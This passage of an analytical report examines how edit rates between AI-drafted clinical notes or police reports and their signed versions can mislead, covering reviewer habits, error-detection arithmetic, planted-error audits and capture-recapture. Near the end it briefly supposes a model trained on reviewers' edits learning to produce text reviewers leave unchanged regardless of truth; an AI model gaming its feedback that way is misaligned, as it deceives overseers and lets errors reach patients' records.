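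Sinha and colleagues used screen recordings that a hospital stored for 14 days for technical support and administration. An ethics board allowed this without asking each clinician for consent. The researchers note that watching recordings afterwards makes people less likely to change their behaviour in response to being observed. This makes the data more accurate, but many employees would object to being watched without knowing it. The researchers acknowledge that adding cameras or location trackers could increase privacy concerns.

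Researchers usually respond to these concerns by hiding identities. Preiksaitis and colleagues reported only combined results, and Sanmark and colleagues received data in which codes replaced clinicians' names. Neither safeguard would work for a hospital that wants to find out which doctor is signing notes unread. At Capio, site managers can already monitor how often clinicians edit and transfer drafts.

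Lawyers can also use audit logs in malpractice cases. Signing a draft 15 seconds after opening it could look damning in court, even if the doctor had read it earlier on a phone. Before a hospital treats a short interval as misconduct, it should check for earlier sessions and let the doctor explain, while the logs and recordings still exist.

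## How reviewers' own habits affect the numbers

Some reviewers rewrite every draft to suit their taste, while others sign clumsy text as long as it is correct. An edit rate therefore depends on the reviewer as well as the draft. In the UC Davis pilot, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Differences in draft quality are unlikely to explain all of that range, since everyone used the same software.

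### Light and heavy editors at UC Irvine

The largest set of clinician-level results comes from *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, the Irvine study that counted lay and clinical terms. The researchers grouped the 207 clinicians who each had more than 10 note sections by their average change in the number of lay terms between draft and final text and by their share of sections with no change.

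| Group | Clinicians | Share | Average change in lay terms | Sections with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate editors | 175 | 84.5% | −16.5 | 5.5% |
| High-intensity editors | 28 | 13.5% | −133.2 | 1.7% |
| Minimal editors | 4 | 1.9% | Near 0 | 100% |

These groups may not be natural types. The researchers used k-means clustering and set the number of groups to three, so the method would have produced three groups even if clinicians varied smoothly from light to heavy editing.

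Differences between the drafts also explain part of the gap. The average drafted note contained about 108 lay terms, so clinicians who removed an average of 133 per note must have started with longer drafts than most. Measuring the percentage of terms removed would have been fairer to these clinicians than counting them.

Clinicians differed most when they edited the history of the present illness. The interquartile range of the clinicians' median changes, or the spread of the middle half, was 35.6 lay terms for the history, 13.5 for the assessment and plan, 7.0 for results and 3.8 for the physical exam. Section length probably explains some of this, because the median share of lay terms removed varied much less, from 60.4% to 71.4%.

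The paper reports statistically significant differences between clinicians (p < 0.001). However, the test it describes compares the four note sections, using one summary figure per clinician. The result is good evidence that editing differs by section, but not that clinicians differ from one another.

The paper also concludes that specialty did not drive the editing profiles, because the profiles did not differ significantly between medical, surgical and primary care clinicians (p = 0.083). This is weak evidence, since three broad groups can hide differences between the specialties within them. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, primary care and specialist clinicians differed little in whether their edits made notes more or less certain, but individual specialties differed significantly.

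### A model of the edit rate

A simple model treats the edit rate for one document as a sum:

Edit rate = overall mean + reviewer effect + specialty effect + draft effect + noise

The reviewer effect is how far a reviewer's usual edit rate lies above or below the average for their specialty. The draft effect covers anything about the draft that would make any reviewer edit it more or less, including its errors. Noise is everything else, such as an interruption.

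In this invented example, three reviewers from one specialty each edit the same three drafts. The figures are percentages of words changed.

| | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Reviewer's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | 5 | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| Baker | 15 | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Costa | 40 | 45 | 65 | 50 |
| **Draft's mean** | 20 | 25 | 45 | 30 |

The overall mean is 30%. Ahmed's effect is −15 points, Baker's is −5 and Costa's is +20. The effects of drafts 1, 2 and 3 are −10, −5 and +15 points. Adding the mean, the reviewer's effect and the draft's effect gives every cell exactly. For example, Costa's figure for draft 3 is 30 + 20 + 15 = 65%. Real data would also contain noise.

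Every reviewer edited draft 1 the least and draft 3 the most. But hospitals normally assign only one reviewer to each draft. If Costa had reviewed draft 1 and Ahmed draft 3, the hospital would have recorded 40% for the draft that needed the least editing and 30% for the one that needed the most.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in edit rates that comes from differences between reviewers:

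ICC = reviewer variance ÷ (reviewer + specialty + draft + noise variance)

The reviewer variance in the example is the sum of the three squared reviewer effects divided by one less than the number of reviewers, which is (225 + 25 + 400) ÷ 2 = 325. The same calculation for the drafts gives 175. The example has no specialty variance or noise, so the ICC is 325 ÷ (325 + 175), or 0.65. The edit rate depends mostly on the reviewer when the ICC is near 1 and hardly at all when it is near 0.

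A high ICC makes comparisons between small groups of reviewers unreliable, however many documents they review. Suppose two clinics use the same software and each has five physicians, whose habits vary as much as in the example (a standard deviation of about 18 points). Even with thousands of notes, the clinics' averages would differ by more than 10 points in over a third of such comparisons, purely because of who works there. The number of reviewers therefore matters more than the number of notes when comparing two vendors.

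### When the reviewer's share can be estimated

An analyst needs several reviewers and several documents from each. If each reviewer edits only one document, the analyst can't tell a habitual rewriter from someone who happened to receive a bad draft. Each specialty also needs more than one reviewer. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, dermatology, endocrinology, and obstetrics and gynaecology had one physician each, so those physicians' habits can't be separated from the habits of their specialties.

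To separate the draft's effect from noise, an analyst needs some drafts that more than one person has edited. Routine records rarely include such drafts because one physician signs each note. An analyst can still estimate the reviewers' share of the variation by treating draft and noise as a single quantity, but only if reviewers receive similar drafts. If one physician sees the most complicated patients, edits made because the drafts were difficult will look like that physician's habit of heavy editing.

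Ambient scribes add another difficulty because the reviewer also influences the draft. In the Irvine interviews by Guo and colleagues, clinicians described saying findings such as "regular rhythm" aloud so the software would record them. A physician who does this may get more complete drafts and edit less. The model's reviewer effect would include this difference, although it comes from how the physician speaks during the visit.

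No published study appears to report the ICC for clinicians' edits to AI drafts. Small and colleagues report ICCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but these measure how consistently three senior physicians judged whether hospital-course summaries were complete, concise and cohesive, not differences between the residents who edited the summaries.

The closest evidence comes from machine translation, where researchers have long had several people correct the same text. Koehn and Germann (2014), in *The Impact of Machine Translation Quality on Human Post-editing*, tested four translation systems with four volunteers. Productivity differed by about 20% between systems and by more between volunteers.

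Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, timed 24 professional translators, 12 working into Italian and 12 into Dutch, as they corrected machine translations of the same English texts. A model of editing time explained 93% of the variance when it included the translator's identity and the passage being edited, and 41% when it did not. The difference of 52 percentage points reflects both translators and passages, so it can't be attributed to translators alone. These figures are also for editing time, and the amount of text changed may depend more or less on the translator than time does.

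### How the average can fall when nobody has changed

A department's average edit rate also depends on how many documents each reviewer writes. If one physician changes 5% of words in every draft and another changes 60%, the average across documents will be closer to the rate of whichever physician writes more of them.

| | Light editor's share of notes | Heavy editor's share of notes | Average words changed |
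|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50% | 50% | 32.5% |
| June | 80% | 20% | 16% |

The June average is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16%. It has fallen by half, although neither physician has changed how they edit and the drafts may be no better. The heavy editor might have gone on leave, or stopped using the scribe because the drafts needed so much rewriting.

The average can even fall while every reviewer edits more. If the light editor's rate had risen to 8% by June and the heavy editor's to 65%, the average would still have dropped, to 19.4%. Switching to the median would not help, because once the light editor writes most of the notes, the median note is one of theirs.

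The number of notes varies greatly between physicians. At UC Davis it ranged from 10 to 809, so an average over all notes gives the physician with the most notes about 80 times as much weight as the one with the fewest.

Analysts can avoid the problem by keeping each physician's weight fixed. With January's equal weights, the average in the table is 32.5% in both months. This works only for physicians who wrote notes in both periods, so analysts should also report how many joined or left. A plot with one line per physician shows the same thing without a model.

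### Comparing reviewers with their own past

Fixed weights keep changes in who is writing from affecting the numbers, and comparing each reviewer with their own earlier work also accounts for how much they usually edit. If Costa's rate falls from 50% to 35% after a software update, a long-standing habit of rewriting cannot explain the drop.

Reviewers' habits also change over time. *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits* (2017) tested a system that learned from translators' corrections as they worked. Editing times fell, but more because the translators gained experience over successive days than because the system learned. A hospital that compared the first month with the sixth could credit the software with an improvement that came from practice. Reviewers may also edit less because they have grown complacent.

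Updating the software for some clinicians a month or two before the others would help separate these explanations. Both groups gain experience during that time, but only one receives the new drafts. Analysts should also avoid choosing reviewers because they had an unusual month, since their rates will probably move back towards normal whether or not the software changes.

Reviewers can also serve as their own controls within a single period. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared the AI-assisted and conventional notes of 116 emergency clinicians who wrote both. The median difference in active editing time was 0.17 minutes (about 10 seconds), which was not statistically significant. This design controls for differences between clinicians but not between visits. If clinicians used the AI scribe mainly for simple cases, its notes would have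 taken less time for that reason.

### Giving several reviewers the same draft

When several people edit the same draft, the analyst can see which changes they have in common. Before their main experiment, Sarti and colleagues had three translators correct each passage. The researchers marked a word as a likely minor error if two translators changed it, and as a likely major error if all three did. Edits that only one translator made were more likely to reflect taste.

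Counting only the edits that reviewers agree on would leave few to study if reviewers rarely agree. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) had three radiologists review the reports for each patient's X-ray study. At least two agreed on a correction in 20.0% of the AI-written reports and 14.6% of the original human reports. Agreement also doesn't prove that the draft was wrong, because all the reviewers may share a convention. A correction that only one reviewer makes may also be the most important one in the document.

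Translation and radiology suit this design because every reviewer can see the source text or the image. A colleague who reviews a visit note was not at the visit, so they would need the recording and the chart. The design also adds considerable work, so hospitals could reserve it for a small sample, perhaps 20 or 30 drafts spread across note types.

### Randomising drafts or software versions

If a computer assigns drafts to reviewers at random, each reviewer should receive a similar mix of good and bad ones over time. If one reviewer still consistently changes drafts more than another, the difference is probably due to the reviewers. Clinics could do this for patient messages in a shared inbox, where any of several nurses may answer.

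Visit notes are harder to assign to reviewers at random because the physician who saw the patient has to sign them. The hospital can instead randomise the software, for example by using the old prompt for a random half of each physician's visits and the new one for the rest. Every physician then edits drafts from both versions, so their habits affect both averages about equally.

When each reviewer can test only one version, it helps to balance the groups first. Sarti and colleagues timed their translators on a few documents and ranked them as faster, average or slower. They then randomly split each speed group across four ways of highlighting possible errors. Each condition had three translators per language, so one person's unusual habits could still affect a result.

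Reviewers can respond differently to the same change, even in a randomised comparison. Suppose a new version produces shorter drafts, and a heavy editor's rate falls from 60% to 40% while a light editor's stays at 5%. The average fall is 10 points, although neither editor's rate fell by that amount. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) used a mixed-effects model to allow for such differences. The model gives each translator a random intercept for their usual level and a random slope for how much they respond to a change in conditions. Estimating the slopes takes a lot of data, and the researchers planned to drop them if the software could not fit the full model.

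### Editing drafts that people wrote

A reviewer's edits to human-written text provide a baseline for their edits to AI drafts. A physician who changes 60% of an AI draft and 58% of a colleague's probably edits every draft heavily. If the same physician changed only 10% of the colleague's draft, the heavier edits to the AI draft would be a response to something about its writing or content.

The NYU Langone study by Small and colleagues shows how to collect such a baseline. Ten residents edited AI-written and physician-written summaries of the same 100 hospital stays, in random order and without knowing who had written which. They had three minutes per summary and changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. Without the second figure, the first might have seemed to reflect badly on the AI.

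The baseline depends on the quality of the human drafts. At NYU, physicians add to these summaries throughout a patient's stay and are expected to tidy them before discharge, so some drafts may have been cluttered. The residents edited to a written standard, which would have limited the influence of personal taste.

Hiding the author is important because reviewers may edit less when they trust the source. Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* describes a study in which reviewers did not make significantly more changes to raw machine translations than to translations a person had already corrected. One of the researchers suspected that the reviewers had expected all the text to be correct. Readers could easily mistake this result for evidence that the raw translations were as good as the corrected ones.

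*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* estimates how much editing clinicians would save if they received drafts from one another. Three clinicians each answered the same 40 patient messages, and the researchers treated one clinician's answer as a draft for another. These drafts would have saved only 24% of the expected edits. The best AI drafts saved 25% to 26%, so they matched a given clinician's answer about as well as a colleague's did. But a clinician given a draft might accept a sentence they would never have written themselves.

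Researchers can also measure the effect of style directly. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) altered human-written chest X-ray reports to imitate differences in how radiologists organise a report, choose terms and express uncertainty. Radiologists then judged whether the new versions were realistic and clinically equivalent to the originals. The study was designed to test automatic scores for AI reports, but a hospital could produce equivalent versions in the same way and calculate the edit distance between them. If that distance is often 30%, a 30% edit rate is not evidence that the AI draft contained an error.

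### When a personal edit reflects clinical judgement

Some of the reviewing habits that these remedies treat as a source of error exist for good reason. Of the 30 clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed, 25 described editing to make notes more precise or complete for their specialty. Rheumatologists said that drafts often didn't record whether a patient's disease activity was low, moderate or high. For another specialist, the AI sometimes linked drugs prescribed for an overactive bladder to recurrent urinary infections instead, which made the treatment look inappropriate.

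Suppose a rheumatologist adds disease activity to every note and changes 20% of the text, while the clinic's other physicians change 8%. The model would attribute the extra 12 percentage points to the reviewer or the specialty. Subtracting them would make the edit rates easier to compare, but it would also remove the evidence that the software keeps leaving out something rheumatologists need. A reviewer who catches more errors than their colleagues would also have a high reviewer effect, and the adjustment would discount those corrections as personal habit.

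Jeong and colleagues point out that personal edits can also change clinical content, such as how firmly a note states a conclusion. In the Dartmouth study of patient messages, clinicians seldom agreed on when to include a contingency plan, such as whom to call if symptoms get worse. Some thought the benefit did not justify the burden on the patient, which is a medical opinion as much as a writing preference.

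A clinician may also have a good reason for rejecting an accurate draft. According to the workshop slides that open with Lee's talk, Yazdany, the UCSF rheumatologist, never uses the scribe's assessment and plan, because writing that section is part of thinking through the case. Yazdany might therefore keep writing it even if the scribe's drafts improved.

Analysts should therefore publish the edit rate both before and after adjusting for reviewers, and read a sample of edits from the people with the largest reviewer effects. If the sample shows a rheumatologist repeatedly adding disease activity, the hospital can ask the vendor to include it in the drafts.

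## Why a low edit rate does not show that drafts are accurate

Even after an analyst has allowed for reviewers' habits, a low correction rate may mean either that the drafts contained few errors or that the reviewers missed most of them. Comparing drafts with signed documents can't show which is true, because a missed error appears unchanged in both.

### The same correction rate can hide different numbers of errors

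Let p be the share of drafts that contain an error, and d the share of those errors that reviewers catch. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that no draft contains more than one error and that reviewers add none of their own. Then:

- Share of drafts corrected = p × d
- Share of signed documents with a retained error = p × (1 − d)

| Drafts with an error (p) | Errors caught (d) | Drafts corrected | Signed documents with an error |
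|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 90% |

A hospital that looks only at edits sees only the third column, which is 10% in every row. Statisticians call this an identification problem because the data determine only the product of p and d, and many pairs of values have the same product. Even with a million draft-final pairs, the hospital would have a very precise estimate of the 10% but still not know the number of retained errors.

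A falling edit rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose a software update cuts the share of drafts with an error from 20% to 10%. Reviewers see fewer mistakes and check less carefully, so the share they catch falls from 90% to 50%. The hospital sees corrections fall from 18% of drafts to 5%, but the share of signed documents with an error rises from 2% to 5%, even though the drafts have improved.

### How stylistic edits hide a change in error-catching

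Reviewers also edit for style. Let s be the share of drafts that they would change for style, whether or not the draft contains an error. A draft stays unedited only if the reviewer corrects nothing, which has probability 1 − pd, and changes nothing for style, which has probability 1 − s. If the two are independent, the chance of both is the product, so:

Share edited = 1 − (1 − pd)(1 − s)

The table shows the share edited when 20% of drafts contain an error.

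| Errors caught (d) | No style edits | s = 10% | s = 50% | s = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 28% | 60% | 92% |
| 50% | 10% | 19% | 55% | 91% |
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

If 20% of drafts contain errors and reviewers restyle 90% of all drafts, regardless of whether they contain errors, the share edited is 92% when reviewers catch every error and 90% when they catch none. The share of documents that still contain errors after review rises from zero to 20% between those two cases. In general, if p is the share of drafts with errors, s is the share restyled, and d is the share of errors caught, a change in d changes the share edited by p(1 − s) times as much, which is close to zero when s is close to 1.

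The UC Davis pilot illustrates how small the effect could be in practice. Physicians there edited 85.1% of the 960 notes with edit data, and reported a serious error in 5.3% of the drafts they rated. If they caught every serious error and made all other edits for style, the formula gives an s of 84.3%. If the same physicians then stopped catching serious errors, the unedited share would rise from 14.9% to 15.7%. A hospital would need about 30,000 notes from before the change and another 30,000 from after it to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

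The assumption of independence is a simplification. A physician who is rewording a sentence may notice a wrong dose in it, and clumsy drafts may contain more errors. Either effect would change the figures, but the analyst would still have one observed rate and three unknowns.

Classifying edits by hand or by software can remove s, because it separates corrections from changes of style. The analyst still knows only the product p × d and cannot determine p or d separately. Reviewers can also add errors, which Jeong and colleagues warn about in the instructions for their edit tagger. The formula for retained errors omits these added errors, so it understates how many errors the signed documents contain.

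### Fewer edits but more invented content at NYU Langone

In the NYU Langone study by Small and colleagues, the AI's drafts needed less editing than physicians' drafts, but the edited versions had more factual problems. The researchers randomly selected 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting 4 to 8 days. Each admission had one summary of the hospital stay written by the patient's physicians and another generated by software in the Epic record system using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

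Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) had 10 minutes to read the patient's record, then 3 minutes to edit each version blind. They were told to make each summary complete, concise, cohesive and "confabulation-free", meaning free of invented or mistaken statements.

| Average per summary | AI-written | Physician-written |
|---|---|---|
| Text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Change in meaning (embedding score) | 2.4% | 4.9% |
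| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
| Words after editing | 237 | 207 |

Eight senior hospital physicians then compared the edited summaries in pairs, again without knowing who had written the drafts. Two of them judged each pair, for a total of 200 judgements. A score of 10 meant that the summary based on the AI's draft was significantly better, and −10 meant that the summary based on the physicians' draft was significantly better.

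| Quality | Average score | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.00 | Yes |
| Concise | −1.02 | No |
| Cohesive | 0.70 | No |
| Confabulation-free | −0.98 | Yes |

The combined score slightly favoured the AI's drafts, but the difference was not significant. On confabulation, the senior physicians saw no difference in 129 of the 200 judgements. They preferred the summary from the physicians' draft in 52, though only slightly in 43 of those, and the summary from the AI's draft in 19.

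Residents changed less of the AI's drafts than of the physicians', from which Small and colleagues conclude that the AI's drafts were closer to the quality standard. The completeness scores support this conclusion. Residents also added 82% more characters to the physicians' drafts than to the AI's, as we would expect if the physicians' drafts had more gaps.

This reasoning holds for completeness and structure but not for accuracy. The research team spent six weeks designing a prompt around the standard the residents edited towards, while the physicians' drafts were running notes from the stay. The AI's drafts would therefore have needed less reshaping even if they contained more false statements, and the residents could correct only the ones they noticed.

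The residents did not know which drafts came from the AI, so their failure to correct errors does not show that they trusted AI too much. They may still have recognised its style, or a fluent paragraph may discourage checking whoever wrote it. Small and colleagues describe their result as the first evidence that AI drafts may lead time-pressed clinicians to make more documentation errors. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, Small said that AI can convince clinicians its output is correct.

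The study can't show whether residents caught a smaller share of the errors in the AI's drafts than in the physicians' drafts, because the senior physicians rated only the edited summaries. Suppose that, after editing, 10% of the summaries from AI drafts and 5% of those from physician drafts contained false statements. This could happen if 20% of the AI's drafts and 10% of the physicians' drafts had contained false statements and residents had corrected half of each. It could also happen if 10% of both had contained them and residents had corrected none of the AI's drafts and half of the physicians'. Rating the unedited drafts as well would have shown which explanation was right.

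The AI's drafts may have started with more errors. The models could not read a whole record at once, so the software wrote summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. The senior physicians blamed many of the confabulations on misordered events and awkward wording. Newer models can read much longer records, so this weakness should be less common now.

The difference in confabulation is also less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. The analysis treated all 200 judgements as independent, although two physicians had judged each pair. The two gave exactly the same rating only 26% to 47% of the time, depending on which quality they were rating. The researchers did not assess whether the false statements could have harmed a patient.

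NYU Langone has since added a link from each fact in a draft to the note it came from. These links should make errors easier to catch, but a further fall in the edit rate would not show that they do. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the hospital also plans a randomised trial of the tool's effect on note quality and time.

### Most physicians missed the errors in a messaging simulation

Researchers can measure d directly if they know beforehand which drafts are wrong. Biro and colleagues did this in a 2025 simulation with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area. As described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained significant errors:

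- a drug name with a typographical error
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that did not recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, so d was about one-third in this test. Only one of the 20 physicians fixed all four faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and between 7 and 9 sent each faulty draft with no edits.

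Physicians often edited a faulty draft without correcting the error. Between 11 and 13 of them edited each draft, but no more than 7 corrected the error. At least four physicians per draft therefore changed something else and sent the error to the patient. A dashboard that counted every edited draft as reviewed would have included these.

Four of the 18 drafts (22%) contained an error. If physicians caught a third of those, they corrected about 7% of all drafts and sent about 15% with an error. Yet in a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

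The one-third figure comes from only four errors and 20 people, so it is not a general estimate of how many errors physicians catch. The patients were also fictitious, so a mistake had no consequences. Physicians in a real clinic might be more careful, or more hurried. The researchers also suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made physicians less vigilant. If so, physicians might catch an even smaller share of errors in real drafts, where errors are probably rarer.

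### Measuring the share of errors caught with planted errors

A hospital can run a similar test by inserting known errors into drafts and counting how many its reviewers remove. If reviewers remove 40 of 60 planted errors, d is 67%, with a plausible range of 54% to 77%. The test needs no recording or chart review, because the hospital already knows what the errors are. Some products also plant errors in live use, but a simulation is safer because a missed error can't reach a patient's record.

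The main weakness of planting errors is that they may be easier or harder to find than real ones. A dose of 5,000 mg stands out, but a draft that says "continue" where the doctor said "stop" reads naturally. The number of errors in each document also matters. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of software that looks for omissions in AI-drafted notes, planted one error per note and acknowledges that a real note contains several. A reviewer who finds one mistake might check the rest of the note more closely, or stop looking.

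Reviewers may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. If they do, the result is closer to the share of errors they can catch than to the share they catch in routine work.

### Checking a random sample again

A second reviewer can check a random sample of drafts and signed versions against the recording and the chart. A police department that keeps Draft One's first drafts could do the same with its body-camera footage.

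The sample has to include documents that the reviewer left unedited. This invented example has 200 documents, each with at most one error.

| | Edited | Unedited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in draft, corrected | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Error in draft, retained | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| No error in draft | 96 | 74 | 170 |
| **All documents** | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The drafts contained 30 errors and the reviewers corrected 15, so d is 50%. An auditor who looked only at edited documents would find 24 errors, 15 of them corrected, and estimate d at 63%. Leaving out unedited documents can only raise the estimate, because those documents can contain missed errors but no corrections.

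*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) used this method on 217 dictated notes from two US health organisations. Speech-recognition software wrote each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript from the audio and compared it with all three versions. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's future care, including through billing or a lawsuit.

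| Version | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition draft | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the physician | 21 | 7.8% |

The fall from 63.6% to 7.8%, which the first section described as the effect of human review, was mostly the transcriptionists' work. The text had 41 clinically significant errors when it reached the physicians and 21 after their review. This is a net reduction of about half, because the physicians may have introduced some of the 21 themselves. The total number of errors fell by only 29%, from 461 to 328.

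The physicians' edits would have given little indication of this. Physicians made stylistic changes to 71 notes, while the number of notes with a clinically significant error fell by 15. Some physicians also missed gaps that the transcriptionists had marked. Sixteen signed notes still contained question marks in place of an inaudible word, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant.

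These notes came from older technology, and a professional had already corrected them, so physicians may catch a different share of errors in AI drafts. The method also assumes that the auditor finds every error. An auditor will notice most corrected errors, because the edits draw attention to them, but may miss some retained ones. If the auditor in the invented example finds only 12 of the 15 retained errors, d appears to be 15 out of 27, or 56%.

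### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two people who check the same drafts separately can estimate how many errors both of them missed. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. The mathematician George Pólya proposed it for proofreaders in the 1970s. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* notes that the statisticians Deming and Chandra Sekhar had published the same estimate in 1949.

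In a hospital, the clinicians who sign the drafts can act as the first checker. Suppose they corrected 15 errors in the 200 drafts above, and an auditor who checked the same drafts without seeing the edits found 24 errors, 12 of which the clinicians had corrected.

The clinicians caught 12 of the auditor's 24 errors, or 50%. If they also caught 50% of the errors that the auditor missed, their 15 corrections are half of the total, and the drafts contained 30 errors. As a formula:

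Total errors = (found by clinicians × found by auditor) ÷ found by both = (15 × 24) ÷ 12 = 30

Together they found 27 different errors, so the estimate implies three that neither found. The formula for this number in Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* gives the same answer: (15 − 12) × (24 − 12) ÷ 12 = 3.

The estimate depends on several assumptions. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a study that used the method to count hospital patients, lists similar ones.

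- The two checkers work independently.
- For each checker, every error is equally easy to find.
- Everything they count is a real error, by the same definition.
- The analyst can tell when both have found the same error.
- Both check the same version of the draft.

The estimate is also imprecise when the numbers are small, and it is undefined if the checkers found no errors in common. A common adjustment, named after the statistician Douglas Chapman, adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives (16 × 25) ÷ 13 − 1, or 29.8, and the true total could plausibly be from 27 to about 35.

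*Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) proves that the formula becomes accurate with enough errors, provided the proofreaders work independently and each is as likely to notice one error as another. For two people who each catch 80% of errors, the theorem needs about 7,600 errors to guarantee an estimate within 20% of the truth in 95% of cases. The estimate will usually be closer than that, but 30 errors are far too few for the theorem to give a useful guarantee.

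The formula's least realistic assumption is that all errors are equally hard to find. Suppose 40 drafts contain one error each, and 20 of the errors are obvious and 20 are subtle. Each checker finds 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, for a total of 22. On average, 17 of those are errors the other checker also finds, nearly all of them obvious. The formula then gives an estimate of 22 × 22 ÷ 17, or about 28 errors. Since the checkers found 27 different errors between them, the estimate implies that they missed only one or two, when they actually missed 13.

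Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that models of proofreading can be extremely misleading when some misprints are harder to spot than others. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm* adds that in such cases Pólya's formula always underestimates the number of remaining mistakes. Estimates are also wrong when the checkers influence each other. If an auditor sees the clinician's edits first, the two will find more of the same mistakes, and the estimated total will be too low. It will be too high if they divide the work, for example if one concentrates on drug doses and the other on the patient's history.

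Zhou and colleagues collected suitable data, although they did not make this calculation. Two annotators independently marked errors in 33 of the dictated notes. Together they found 329 different errors, including 171 that both marked. The researchers do not say how many of the other 158 each annotator found, but the estimate of missed errors is highest if each found 79. In that case, both missed about 36 errors (79 × 79 ÷ 171), or 10% of the estimated total.

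Even that may be too low. Minor changes to ordinary English words made up 80% of the errors that only one annotator marked, so some kinds of error were probably harder to notice than others. The annotators also had an accurate transcript to compare with each note, which a busy physician does not have.

### Omissions are harder to catch

Omissions are hard to spot because nothing on the page shows that something is missing. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, give this as a reason clinician review can't catch every flaw in an AI-drafted note.

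Omissions are also common. *For the record* cites rates of 1.47% of note sentences for invented content and 3.45% of transcript sentences for omissions. Of these errors, 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions could cause major harm. Major errors of each kind therefore affect about 0.6% of the sentences in the note or transcript, but major omissions may be more numerous because a transcript usually has more sentences than the note. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 10 physicians who commented on AI summaries of patients' charts also reported missing information more often than invented information.

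*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes an earlier study in which physicians reviewed notes without the source and caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions. Software did no better, with the best versions catching 24.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, or 36.9% at a rate of 6.2%. Physicians have done better in other studies, but on easier tasks.

A test that plants only false statements will therefore overestimate d. Suppose 60% of the errors in real drafts are omissions and the rest are false statements. If reviewers catch 30% of the omissions and 80% of the false statements, they catch 50% of all errors. A hospital that planted only false statements would measure d as 80%. If 20% of its drafts contained an error, it would estimate that 4% of signed documents still contained one, when the true figure was 10%.

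Capture-recapture is least reliable for omissions, because they are often subtle enough for both checkers to miss. An auditor can reduce the problem by listening to the recording and writing down the facts that matter before opening the note to check whether each one is there. An auditor who reads the note first can easily accept its account of what was important.

The auditor also needs a rule for what counts as an omission, since no note records everything a patient says. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that, in one set of real notes, changing the standard raised the share with a reportable omission from 27.8% to 96.5%. Without a fixed rule, a hospital could lower its apparent error rate by choosing a more lenient auditor. A workable rule would count only information that could change the patient's treatment or follow-up.

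Some omissions are discovered only after the note is signed. Sorin and Klang give the example of a note that leaves out a patient's breathlessness, so the next clinician doesn't know the patient mentioned it. They propose tracking errors into later notes, referrals, orders and AI summaries. A hospital could start with the errors that its auditors found in signed notes, then check the patients' later records to see which errors clinicians corrected and which reappeared in other documents.

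## When edit rates become targets or training data

An edit rate is even harder to interpret once someone has a reason to change it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government tries to use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

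Edit rates can become misleading when people or models adapt to them. An officer who must change 10% of a report may do so without checking any facts. If a company trains a model on reviewers' edits, the model may learn to write text that reviewers leave alone, whether or not it is true.

### Requiring officers to change part of the draft

Police departments can set a minimum for how much officers edit Draft One's reports. According to Axon's guide, an administrator can choose 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the draft's words. The software then either blocks a report that falls short or warns the officer and lets them continue. It checks when the officer submits the report or copies the text, so edits made later in another company's records system do not count.

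| Edit | Counts towards the threshold |
|---|---|
| Moving words without changing them | Yes |
| Removing words | Yes |
| Typing new text in place of a placeholder | Yes |
| Removing the placeholder's own text | No |
| Removing a planted absurd sentence | No |

The last two rules stop officers from getting credit for deletions the software requires. But none of the rules depends on whether an edit makes the report more accurate.

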